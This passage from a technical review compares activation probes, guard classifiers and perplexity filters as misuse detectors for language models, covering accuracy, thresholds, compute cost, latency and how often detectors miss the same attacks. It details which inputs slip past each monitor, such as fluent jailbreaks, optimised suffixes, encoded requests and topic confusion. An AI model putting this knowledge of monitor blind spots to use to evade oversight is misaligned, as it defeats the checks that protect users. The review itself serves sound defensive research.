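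Small differences in overall error don't establish a ranking either. Most of the confidence intervals that Kramár and colleagues calculated overlap. They also measure different kinds of uncertainty, since a probe's interval estimates how much the result could change if someone trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while Flash's reflects the limited number of test prompts. The gap between 2.04% and 2.64% is therefore weak evidence that Flash is better overall, but the gap on narrative rewrites is too large to explain by chance in the choice of test prompts.

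### Asking a model directly

McKenzie and colleagues gave their prompted guards an adjustable score. They showed the model a conversation and two prepared answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and computed the score from the relative probabilities the model assigned to the answers. They also tried four versions of the prompt for each model, and the choice of version made a large difference for some of the smaller models.

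The test contained 6,461 texts, half of them high-stakes, from six outside collections, including medical records, conversations with simulated tool use and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and filtered the training examples and also labelled the test texts. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. McKenzie and colleagues removed the texts that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, so the remaining ones are probably easier to classify than live traffic.

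At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best guard caught 55%. The difference was much smaller in AUROC, at 0.916 for the probe and 0.929 for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The figures at 1% are rough because one of the six collections had only 43 low-stakes texts, too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate.

The AUROC comparison is also uncertain because the paper reports conflicting scores for the prompted models. In a second table, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B has an AUROC of 0.970, which would make its lead over the probe about four times as large. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.887, but the prompted model's score is 0.877 in one place and 0.916 in the other. The probe is either slightly better or clearly worse than prompting the model, depending on which score is right.

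For the 70-billion-parameter model, both figures are better for prompting than for the probe. The probe read the same model's hidden states, so it evidently missed some information that the model could use when prompted. The cause might be the training data rather than a limit of probes, because the probe was trained only on synthetic texts. When McKenzie and colleagues continued its training on labelled texts from the collections used in the test, as few as 32 examples improved it noticeably. With more examples, the probe outperformed the prompted model on those collections.

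The result shows that a company with even a few dozen labelled conversations from its own service should probably use them for additional training. It doesn't show that a probe adapts better than a guard, because the fine-tuned guards did not get the same training.

Results varied more between collections than the averages show. On the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the closest of the six collections to misuse, the probes did better than every guard except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On texts about mental health, they did worse than nearly all the guards, and McKenzie and colleagues could not explain why. High-stakes conversations are also often legitimate, as when a patient asks about chest pain. The study is therefore good evidence of how well probes recognise a broad property of a conversation, but only indirect evidence of how well they recognise misuse.

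### Guards used as shipped

Many companies run a downloaded guard without further training, so comparing probes with such a guard is useful in practice. But the comparison can favor probes for reasons unrelated to their use of hidden states. Developers usually train a probe on examples of the task and choose its threshold on similar data, while the guard keeps its original training and threshold.

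Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the threshold separately in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a study of compliance with regulations rather than misuse. In each test case, the detector had to decide whether a described action broke a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They fitted a separate difference-of-means probe for each of 20 regulatory domains, using the final token's hidden state in Llama-3.2-1B.

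They first ran the guards at their original thresholds. They then reset each threshold using ten labelled pairs, each consisting of a compliant case and a violation:

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at original threshold | F1 after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| Prompted general model, 8 billion parameters | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 |
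| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |

Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of only 0.158, which would mean it caught about 9% of violations if every flag was right. Its AUROC of 0.908 shows that it still gave most violations higher scores than compliant cases. Its developers had trained it to flag things like violence and weapons, so a violation such as keeping customer records for too long received a low score in absolute terms. Lowering the threshold raised F1 to 0.804 without changing the guard or its AUROC.

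The probe's F1 was more than five times Qwen3Guard's at the original thresholds, but only about 11% higher after the reset. Nearly all of the apparent advantage therefore came from the thresholds. Published comparisons that report only F1, accuracy or detection rate for guards at their default settings could be misleading in the same way.

Ten pairs were enough here because half of the test cases were violations, but screening live traffic would require more. If none of ten harmless examples exceeds a threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

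A guard's accuracy also depends on whether it receives the text as a user's prompt or as a model's answer. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, WildGuard's AUROC was 0.785 with the text as a prompt and 0.875 with it as an answer. An earlier draft had used the prompt format for several guards and so understated their accuracy. The table uses the better format for each guard.

Resetting the threshold doesn't remove the advantage of training on the task. After training on these compliance cases, even a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.896, almost as high as the 0.908 of Qwen3Guard, which had no such training. When Sadhu and colleagues trained the probe on ten other datasets and left this one out, its AUROC on the compliance cases fell to 0.783. That is well below Qwen3Guard and WildGuard (0.875), though the researchers present it as better than deployed guards, citing Llama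 Guard 3 and a guard called SIREN.

The probe did even worse when all compliance data, or all safety data, was removed from its training set. Its AUROC on the missing kind was then about 0.5, which is chance. Qwen3Guard handled an unfamiliar task much better. This was an unusually simple probe on a very small model, so a better probe might transfer more. Still, the result suggests that a company should be wary of relying on a probe for kinds of harm that its training examples don't cover.

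Developers of commercial detection software have published a comparison with both kinds of unfairness. They trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B using 18 public collections, leaving out one collection at a time for testing. This is stricter than testing on held-out prompts from the same collections, but the training data could still include other collections of the same kind of attack. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as shipped, and also asked Llama-3.1-8B itself to classify the prompts:

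| Detector | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless business requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, higher threshold | 64.7% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Probe, lower threshold | 69.7% | 71.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 60.0% | 4.4% |

The prompted model caught far more direct requests than the probe, but the developers describe it as worse in every category. They have a commercial interest in showing that existing guards are inadequate. The probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard 3 at a similar false-positive rate, but Meta trained that guard to recognise harmful content rather than attempts at manipulation. The probe and the guards all had false-positive rates far too high for refusing requests. Even at the higher threshold, the probe would flag about 37,000 of every million harmless requests,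 and the developers recommend it only as part of a larger system.

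## Compute cost and delay

A linear probe adds almost no computation to a model that a company already runs, whereas a guard can increase the total by a quarter or more. More computation doesn't always mean a longer wait for users, because a guard can run at the same time as the protected model. But even a check that needs little computation causes a delay if the answer has to wait for it.

### Operations per token

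A forward pass, which runs text once through all of a model's layers, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A linear probe needs the same two operations for each number it reads. If the probe reads L layers with d numbers in each hidden state, and a guard has N parameters, the costs per token are about

probe: 2Ld

guard: 2N.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use these formulas to compare a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, with a guard the size of Gemma 3 4B. They take L as 46 and d as 4,096, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. The guard needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

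However, Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog. The other figures may come from the older Gemma 2 27B, whose configuration on Hugging Face has 46 layers, each with 32 attention heads of 128 numbers, or 4,096 in total. With the correct values, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations, and the ratio of the guard's computation to the probe's falls to about 12,000. The correction nearly doubles the probe's computation, but it is still negligible next to the guard's.

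The next table applies the same arithmetic to other detectors, with Gemma 3 27B as the protected model. The Gemma parameter counts come from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and leave out the component that processes images.

| Computation | Operations per token | Share of the protected model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 10,752 | 0.00002% |
| Linear probe on all 62 layers | 666,624 | 0.0012% |
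| Probe with a small neural network on one layer | 1.1 million | 0.002% |
| Perplexity from a reference model with 100 million parameters | 0.2 billion | 0.4% |
| Guard with 4 billion parameters | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| Protected model | 54 billion | 100% |

The small neural network has two layers of width 100, as in the probes of Kramár and colleagues. They estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a Gemini model as a guard.

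For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number of parameters in use. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard therefore needs about 7.2 billion operations per token, slightly fewer than the 4-billion-parameter guard, even though it has 21 billion parameters in total. The formula omits the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the compute a guard needs on long documents.

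Some probes are large enough to add noticeable computation. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained probes of different sizes on all layers of Llama-3.2-3B. On ToxicChat, a probe with about 3,000 parameters reached an F1 score of 73.5%, one with 100,000 reached 80.5%, and one with 35 million reached 84.5%. The largest has its own attention at every layer and adds roughly 1% to the model's computation, or more on long prompts. A separate classifier with 780 million parameters scored 82.2%.

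### Perplexity from a separate or a shared model

Computing perplexity with a separate reference model takes one extra forward pass. A reference model with 100 million parameters, slightly smaller than the smallest GPT-2, needs about 300 times as many operations as the all-layer probe but about a fortieth as many as the 4-billion-parameter guard.

A filter can instead reuse the protected model's own token probabilities. For an answer, this takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to choose each token. For a prompt, the extra computation depends on the serving software. Generating an answer requires next-token probabilities only after the last prompt token, so the software can skip calculating them for earlier tokens, but a perplexity score requires them for every token. In Gemma 3 27B, this step compares a hidden state of 5,376 numbers with 262,208 possible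 tokens, which takes 2 × 5,376 × 262,208, or about 2.8 billion, operations per token. If the software normally skips the step, reusing the protected model takes about 14 times as much computation as running the small reference model.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used a shared-model score of this kind as a baseline for probes on 12 small models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the score caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts on every model. The prompts were plainly worded requests, which perplexity is badly suited to detecting, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score detects optimised suffixes.

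### Overheads of complete systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite a compute overhead of 23% for Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give about 25% for using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later exchange classifier used 1.5 times as much compute as the input and output classifiers it replaced, so it would add roughly 35% if the older classifiers still added 23%. These guards all check every exchange, and sending a guard only suspicious traffic takes much less compute.

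A guard's percentage overhead depends on both its own size and the size of the model it protects. A 4-billion-parameter guard adds 14% to the compute needed to run Gemma 3 27B but doubles the compute needed for Gemma 3 4B. Kramár and colleagues warn that monitoring every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. A company with a very large model can use a larger guard for the same percentage overhead.

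Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used these rough costs when they compared detectors for Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Detector | Overhead | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe using a mean or moving average | 0.1% | Illustrative only |
| Probe with an appended question | 3% | Approximate |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Illustrative only |
| Guards of four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Approximate |

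The actual compute requirements of the detectors marked "illustrative only" depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential. The figure for linear probes is probably too high, since it is about 80 times the 0.0012% calculated above for a probe on every layer of Gemma. The figure for the retrained layer is consistent with 3% for the appended question plus 1.25% for one layer of an 80-layer model.

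The relative overhead of an appended question is also larger for shorter prompts. A 60-token question lengthens a 2,000-token prompt by 3% but a 100-token prompt by 60%. The same applies to a guard that receives a written policy with each prompt, unless the system stores the guard's intermediate results for the policy and reuses them.

Storing intermediate results matters even more for an exchange classifier, which checks an answer repeatedly as it grows. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the guard checks a 1,000-token answer every 50 tokens. If the guard started from the beginning each time, it would process 50,500 tokens over the 20 checks. With stored results, it processes each token once, or 3,000 in total. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use this technique, called prompt caching, to make repeated checks practical.

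### Delay before the first word

Users notice the time to first token, which is how long they wait before an answer starts to appear. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives a formula for the total delay when a service uses guards on both the prompt and the answer:

total = T(prompt guard) + T(model) + T(answer guard) + 2T(network).

The network term applies when the guards run as external services. The formula assumes that each step waits for the previous one to finish, but steps can often run at the same time. Suppose the protected model takes 300 milliseconds to produce its first token, and a guard takes 80 milliseconds to check the prompt. The user waits 380 milliseconds if the guard runs first, but 300 if both start together, because the guard finishes while the model is still processing the prompt.

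*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a guard that runs first can block a prompt before the protected model processes it. A probe can't do this because it needs the model's hidden states. But if a service blocks 0.1% of its prompts, blocking them early saves only about 0.1% of the model's computation, far less than most guards use.

Many detectors, including guards, mean probes and probes that read the last token, need the whole prompt before they can give a final score. This causes little delay in itself, since the protected model also has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. A probe on a middle layer can finish before the model has computed the first token of its answer. Detectors that append a question, including retrained last layers that use one, do cause a delay because the protected model has to process the extra text.

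*Safety Beyond the Interface* cites measured delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards. Llorente-Saguer measured several detectors on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds. A probe took 4 milliseconds when it shared the protected model's forward pass and 26 when it needed its own. Even 4 milliseconds is much longer than a linear probe's arithmetic should take, so most of it is probably software overhead. The test prompts were short, and a guard would take longer on a long document.

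Running a guard in parallel hides its delay only if there is enough spare hardware. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) tests monitors that look for conflicts between instructions, not misuse, but the timing problem is the same. The protected model was Gemma 4 31B, running on a server with eight H100 GPUs and handling up to 96 requests at once. A monitor that checked the input in parallel raised the median time for a full response from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds, an increase of 17%, probably because it competed with the model for the same GPUs. A monitor that reviewed the draft answer afterwards raised the median to 69.4 seconds, an increase of 48%.

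### Delay while the model writes

If a guard has to approve the complete answer before the user sees any of it, an answer that takes ten seconds to generate would appear all at once after more than ten seconds. Services therefore prefer to check answers while the model writes them.

A probe can score each token as the model produces it. A guard runs separately, so its result arrives at least one forward pass later, and checking in batches adds to the lag. If the protected model writes 50 tokens per second and the guard checks every 50 tokens, the guard receives the first token of each batch about a second after the model writes it. The service can hold back each batch until the guard has checked it, which delays the whole answer by at least a second. It can also show the text immediately, but users will then sometimes see part of a harmful answer before the system stops it. Smaller batches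 shorten the lag but require more guard passes.

Smoothing a probe's scores also delays detection. Suppose the token scores jump from −4 to 3 when an answer turns harmful, and the system stops the answer when the exponential moving average rises above zero. This takes two tokens with an α of 0.5 and nine with the 0.1 that He and colleagues used. At 50 tokens per second, nine tokens take less than a fifth of a second, but a user could read them unless the service held them back.

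More complicated detectors that use hidden states can slow generation noticeably. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes one that checks every token written by Qwen3-8B and adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token on an A800 GPU. For a model that writes 50 tokens per second, the same delay would add about 1.15 seconds to a 500-token answer that otherwise takes 10 seconds, an increase of about 11.5%.

### Memory and serving software

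An operation count also leaves out memory. A guard occupies GPU memory even when idle. At two bytes per parameter, a guard with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that serving Llama-3.2-3B took 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes at peak with a probe and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes with a separate guard. *Safety Beyond the Interface* treats dedicated GPUs as a standard expense of using guards. A company may therefore pay for hardware that its guard uses only part of the time.

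A probe has few weights but processes a lot of data. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B take up about 667 kilobytes per token, and those from one layer take up about 11 kilobytes. A prompt of 900,000 tokens therefore produces 600 gigabytes of hidden states across all layers, or almost 10 gigabytes for one layer.

A live system can compute the probe's score for each token while the hidden state is still in the GPU's fast memory, then keep only the running score or totals. Copying all the hidden states to another machine for scoring could easily take longer than the scoring itself.

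Developers have to build an activation probe into serving software that handles many conversations at once and often splits a model across several chips. Prompt caching complicates this, because the cache holds what the model needs to continue, which normally doesn't include the hidden states that the probe reads. When a conversation resumes from the cache, the system needs the probe's running score from that point, or the new score will leave out everything that came before.

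Bugs in the software that runs a detector can be as serious as a weak detector. During development and testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks. They recommend testing the complete system, since even a perfect classifier can't detect misuse in traffic that never reaches it. Systems that use guard classifiers need the same testing.

### Training on long prompts

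Training a probe usually takes so little compute that developers can try many designs. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested about 100 configurations per dataset, which they say would take too much compute with guards of several billion parameters.

Training an attention probe cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much when they included long prompts in the training data. They stored hidden states from only one layer, but some prompts had up to a million tokens, and the full set did not fit in the memory of the TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software had to keep moving data between the TPUs and their host computers, which left the chips idle much of the time. They wrote a custom data-loading system that increased chip utilization about fivefold.

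The extra training reduced the attention probe's weighted error from 3.53% to 2.38%. The selected probe and the final AlphaEvolve probe came close to 2.38% after training only on short prompts, and the remaining gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. A better way of combining token scores therefore seems to provide most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute.

Training a probe on long prompts takes 22 times as much compute as training it on short ones, but the finished probe takes no more compute to run. The increase matters most to developers who train many probes or have to refit them after model updates.

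## Whether the detectors miss the same inputs

A second detector helps only with attacks that the first one misses. Probes and guards have similar accuracy in many tests, but that doesn't determine how well they work together. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks may miss the same attacks or entirely different ones.

### Joint misses and false alarms

Suppose two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and a service flags a prompt if either detector does. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability as

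P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two detectors miss exactly the same attacks. When each detector misses 10%, both miss 1% if the misses are independent and 5.5% if they correlate at 0.5.

Flagging on either score also adds false alarms. If each detector flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and their false alarms never coincide, the pair flags 0.2%. To bring the total back to 0.1%, a developer has to raise both thresholds until each detector flags 0.05%, and each will then miss more attacks. Suppose each one's miss rate rises from 10% to 14%:

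| Correlation between misses | Both miss, original thresholds | Both miss, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.0% |

A single detector with the original threshold misses 10% at the same false-positive rate. In this example, the pair is worse than one detector once the correlation exceeds about 0.67.

A low correlation between two detectors' misses doesn't always mean that they work well together. Suppose one detector misses 2% of attacks and another misses 50%, including every attack that the first misses. The second detector catches nothing new, yet the correlation is only 0.14, because the first catches most of the attacks that the second misses. The share of attacks that both miss is easier to interpret.

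Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured that share for detectors that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The detectors were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%, and 5.2% were missed by both. Independent misses would have given 1.1%. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43, so the 0.5 in the example is realistic for two detectors of the same type.

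The text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions. Combined with one of the judges, they missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. A judge can miss a dangerous command that contains an obvious string, and a pattern can fail to match one with unusual wording, so it makes sense that they miss different actions.

Yang also found that a detector's accuracy on its own is a poor predictor of what it adds when combined with other detectors. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern set's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions on its own, but caught two that one of the panels had missed.

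These results suggest that two guards will share more misses than a guard and a perplexity filter will, though the study included neither perplexity filters nor probes. It is also less certain than it looks that patterns and judges miss inputs almost independently, because the pattern set's developers had added rules in response to some of the test cases, and the set missed 52.9% of a collection outside its usual subjects.

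### Combining a probe with a guard

The best evidence that a probe and a guard make different errors comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. They reused the jailbreak attempts from their accuracy comparison, along with its probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and its two guards, the larger of which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For each pair, they took a weighted average of the raw scores,

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂,

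and set the threshold so that the pair refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The pairs therefore had no more false alarms on this kind of traffic than the single detectors did.

The probe and the Haiku guard together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two guards helped only modestly, even though that pair needs more computation.

For each pair, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weight α that minimised successful attacks on the test set itself, which makes every ensemble look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku guard, so tuning α probably explains little of that pair's advantage.

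Averaging two detectors' scores can catch attacks that both detectors miss, unlike flagging every prompt that either detector flags. If harmless prompts sometimes get a high score from one detector but rarely get fairly high scores from both, the threshold for the average can be lower than the individual thresholds. The average can then catch an attack that gets a fairly high score from both detectors but that neither would flag alone.

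To explain the improvement, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the attacks. They used the Spearman correlation, which is computed from each attack's rank instead of its score. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku guard than between the two guards.

Rank correlation doesn't measure joint misses, though, because it covers all attacks, including those that both detectors catch easily. Suppose two detectors each miss the 10% of attacks that they score lowest:

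- If both give their lowest scores to the same 10% but otherwise rank the attacks independently, the rank correlation is only about 0.27, even though they miss exactly the same attacks.
- If the two rankings are identical except that the lowest tenth and the second-lowest tenth have swapped places, the correlation is about 0.99, even though no attack escapes both detectors.

The ensemble's lower attack success is therefore better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't explain why the probe and the guard complement each other. Different training examples are an unlikely explanation, because all three detectors learned from the same kind of synthetic data. The probe may use information found only in the protected model's hidden states, or it may just benefit from Sonnet 4 being larger than Haiku 4.5. Pairing the Haiku guard with a guard of Sonnet 4's size would help distinguish these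 explanations, but the larger guard would take far more computation than a probe.

### Misses by kind of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all three types of detector on the same 100 harmful requests. Their perplexity filter scored windows of 16 tokens, their guard had 8 billion parameters, and their two linear probes read an early and a middle layer. They set the thresholds of the filter and the probes to flag 1% of ordinary instructions. The protected models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, both from 2023. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector blocked:

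| Detector | Plain requests | With an optimised suffix | Fluent jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, both models | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard, both models | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe, Vicuna | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Middle-layer probe, Llama 2 | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| Early-layer probe, Vicuna | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe, Llama 2 | 44% | 0% | 0% |

All detectors received the same plain requests and the same prompts with a suffix, so the table limits how many inputs two detectors could both have missed. The filter caught every prompt with a suffix, so adding it to the guard would catch the two that the guard missed. It caught no plain requests, so it wouldn't help the guard there. The guard missed two plain requests and the middle-layer probe on Vicuna missed 11, so at most two got past both. With so few misses, the data can't show whether the guard and the probe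 fail independently.

The automated search that produced the fluent jailbreaks took each detector into account, so different detectors faced different prompts. Two detectors may both miss the same underlying request, but each in a prompt that the other would catch. Such a test therefore can't measure how often two detectors miss the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that an earlier version of their work wrongly described these failures as occurring on the same inputs.

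A probe's misses also depend on the model it protects. The middle-layer probe detected 22% of suffixes with Vicuna and 93% with Llama 2, while the guard detected the same share with both. A company that tests how well a probe complements its guard has to repeat the test when it changes the model. The probes in the table were simple linear ones, so their results are weak evidence about the best designs. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, for example, missed fewer existing jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

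### Requests that succeed against many detectors

When two detectors tend to fail on the same requests, the reason may be that the protected model readily answers those requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by repeating the same attack on Vicuna without any detector. The attack is partly random, so the runs differed, but the correlation between which requests succeeded in one run and which succeeded in another averaged 0.62.

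The study then compared separate attacks on Vicuna with seven different safeguards, including a system prompt that encourages refusals and a method that queries the model with slightly altered copies of the prompt. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard, the correlation between successes ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Even the highest correlation was too close to 0.62 to show that any of these pairs shared a weakness.

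When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request had succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation for these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. For pairs that included the guard, the correlation was at most 0.11 even before the adjustment. But only 3% of attacks succeeded against the guard, too few for a high correlation with a much weaker safeguard.

Yang tried a similar adjustment for the agent judges and attributed between 32% and 62% of their correlation to some actions being harder to judge than others. The estimate varies with the method used to measure difficulty and count misses.

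When two detectors miss the same input, the remedy depends on the cause. If they share a weakness, replacing one with a different type of detector should help. If most detectors handle a few requests badly, the developer may do better to add examples of those requests to the detectors' training data, or to train the protected model to refuse them.

Testing detectors separately also doesn't reliably show how the complete system will perform. Alotaibi and Ahmed used results for individual safeguards to estimate how often attacks would succeed against a combination of them. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to show whether it was too high or too low. They also predicted that all seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the combination refused 83%. Both rates are high partly because the harmless requests came from collections of requests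 designed to look harmful.

### Verdicts that ignore the rule

Different types of detector can make the same error if they rely on the same superficial sign of harm. The clearest example comes from the regulatory cases of Sadhu and colleagues. If a company has kept some personal data for 400 days, a detector should flag the scenario under a written rule that requires deletion within 90 days, but not under one that allows 500 days.

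Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe after altering the rule or the scenario:

| Text given to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

The rule made no measurable difference, and the probe evidently responded to scenarios that sounded like violations. Even a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative film reviews reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on these cases, so much of the signal may come from the negative language used to describe violations.

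Guards with fixed categories, such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, aren't designed to receive the rule, so they can't take it into account. Their results provide no evidence about guards that accept a policy, so Sadhu and colleagues also tested Latent Policy Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard that does receive the rule. It picked the relevant rule from a list 91% to 95% of the time. But when they replaced that rule with one that permitted the behaviour, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

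A stricter test used 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. A set could contain the rules "delete records within 90 days" and "keep records for at least 90 days", with one company that deletes its records after 30 days and another that deletes them after 400. Each rule makes one company compliant and the other not, and swapping the rules reverses both labels, so a detector that reads only the rule or only the scenario can't do better than chance.

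Latent Policy Guard had an AUROC of 0.535 on this test, and the guards with fixed categories scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Probes trained on the original cases scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe trained on the new cases reached 0.670. A prompted general model scored 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token, but 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. The 0.849 figure comes from only 40 of the 200 sets and a single prompt. It shows that a language model can solve the task, but reasoning would cost much more and take much longer.

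In these cases, a probe and a guard would probably make many of the same mistakes, since neither compares the scenario with the rule. The finding matters more for misuse detection when a company's policy differs from the usual idea of harm, as at a security firm that allows its staff to analyse malware. Such a company should check that changing the policy changes its guard's verdicts. Guards that reason before judging, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may do better, but Sadhu and colleagues didn't test it.

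### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A detector can also mistake a dangerous topic for a harmful request. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with 450 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a similarly phrased legitimate one on the same topic. One might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it after an attack.

Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on five open-weight models using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions. The probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test of the same kind. It fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs, and it also fell on the three other sets.

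The thresholds from training still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On Llama 3.1, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a collection designed to test for exaggerated caution, so XSTest did not reveal the problem.

The probes retained some useful information, because the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but scores also varied by topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in a pair about malware, and 6 and 5 in a pair about lock-picking. The order is right in both pairs, but a threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless question about malware.

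Logistic regression and two nonlinear methods, trained on the same hidden states, made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. More suitable training data might help. Schwarz used about 3,000 requests from many categories, with no matched pairs, to train probes that account for how the hidden states vary. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.974, but they also read the hidden states differently, so the extra data may not be the only reason.

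Classifiers that counted words or character sequences had the same weakness as the probes. Their scores fell even further, from 0.976–0.987 on the broad test to 0.535–0.567 on the matched pairs. The broad training data probably let every classifier succeed by learning which topics were dangerous.

When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs from three of the models, the AUROC on unseen pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Probes trained on the main set also scored between 0.930 and 0.982 on two of the other sets. But word-based classifiers trained on matched pairs also recovered, to about 0.955. The harmful and harmless versions must therefore still differ in their wording, and the probes may have learned some of those differences instead of what the user was asking for.

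Language models wrote the pairs and a single person labelled them, so real requests may be easier or harder to tell apart. The publishers of two of the five models had also modified them to refuse less. Still, the results are a good reason to include matched pairs in both a probe's training data and its test data.

Guards have similar problems, though Schwarz didn't test them. Sadhu and colleagues report that WildGuard flagged 75% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that sound dangerous. If a probe and a guard both react to the topic, refusing a request only when both flag it will still leave many false alarms. The results of Kramár and colleagues suggest that the two don't share all their false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 11 more of the harmless cybersecurity requests than their probe did, so requiring both to agree would have removed at least 11 of Flash's false alarms. But some attacks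 that only one of them detects would then get through.

The experimental results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) cannot be used as evidence, because Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and now describes them as unsupported. The paper reported that a probe caught attacks that Llama Guard 3 did not flag, and that some of the probes responded to phrasing rather than harm.

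### Failures by kind of input

The next table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Measured" means researchers have tested that type of detector on such inputs, and "inferred" means the result follows from how the detector works. The measurements show where a detector has failed or succeeded, but they come from different tests, so they don't give a precise ranking.

| Input | Perplexity filter | Guard classifier | Activation probe |
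|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded harmful request | Misses nearly all (measured) | Good guards catch most (measured) | Good probes catch most (measured) |
| Optimised suffix | Catches nearly all (measured) | Catches most (measured) | Varies from none to nearly all (measured) |
| Fluent jailbreak | Misses nearly all (measured) | Varies by guard and attack (measured) | Varies by design and model (measured) |
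| Encoded request | Unreliable by itself (measured) | Misses codes it can't read (inferred) | Works if the protected model can read the code (measured) |
| Answer with innocent words in place of sensitive ones | Misses it (inferred) | Can miss it without the prompt (measured) | Unknown |
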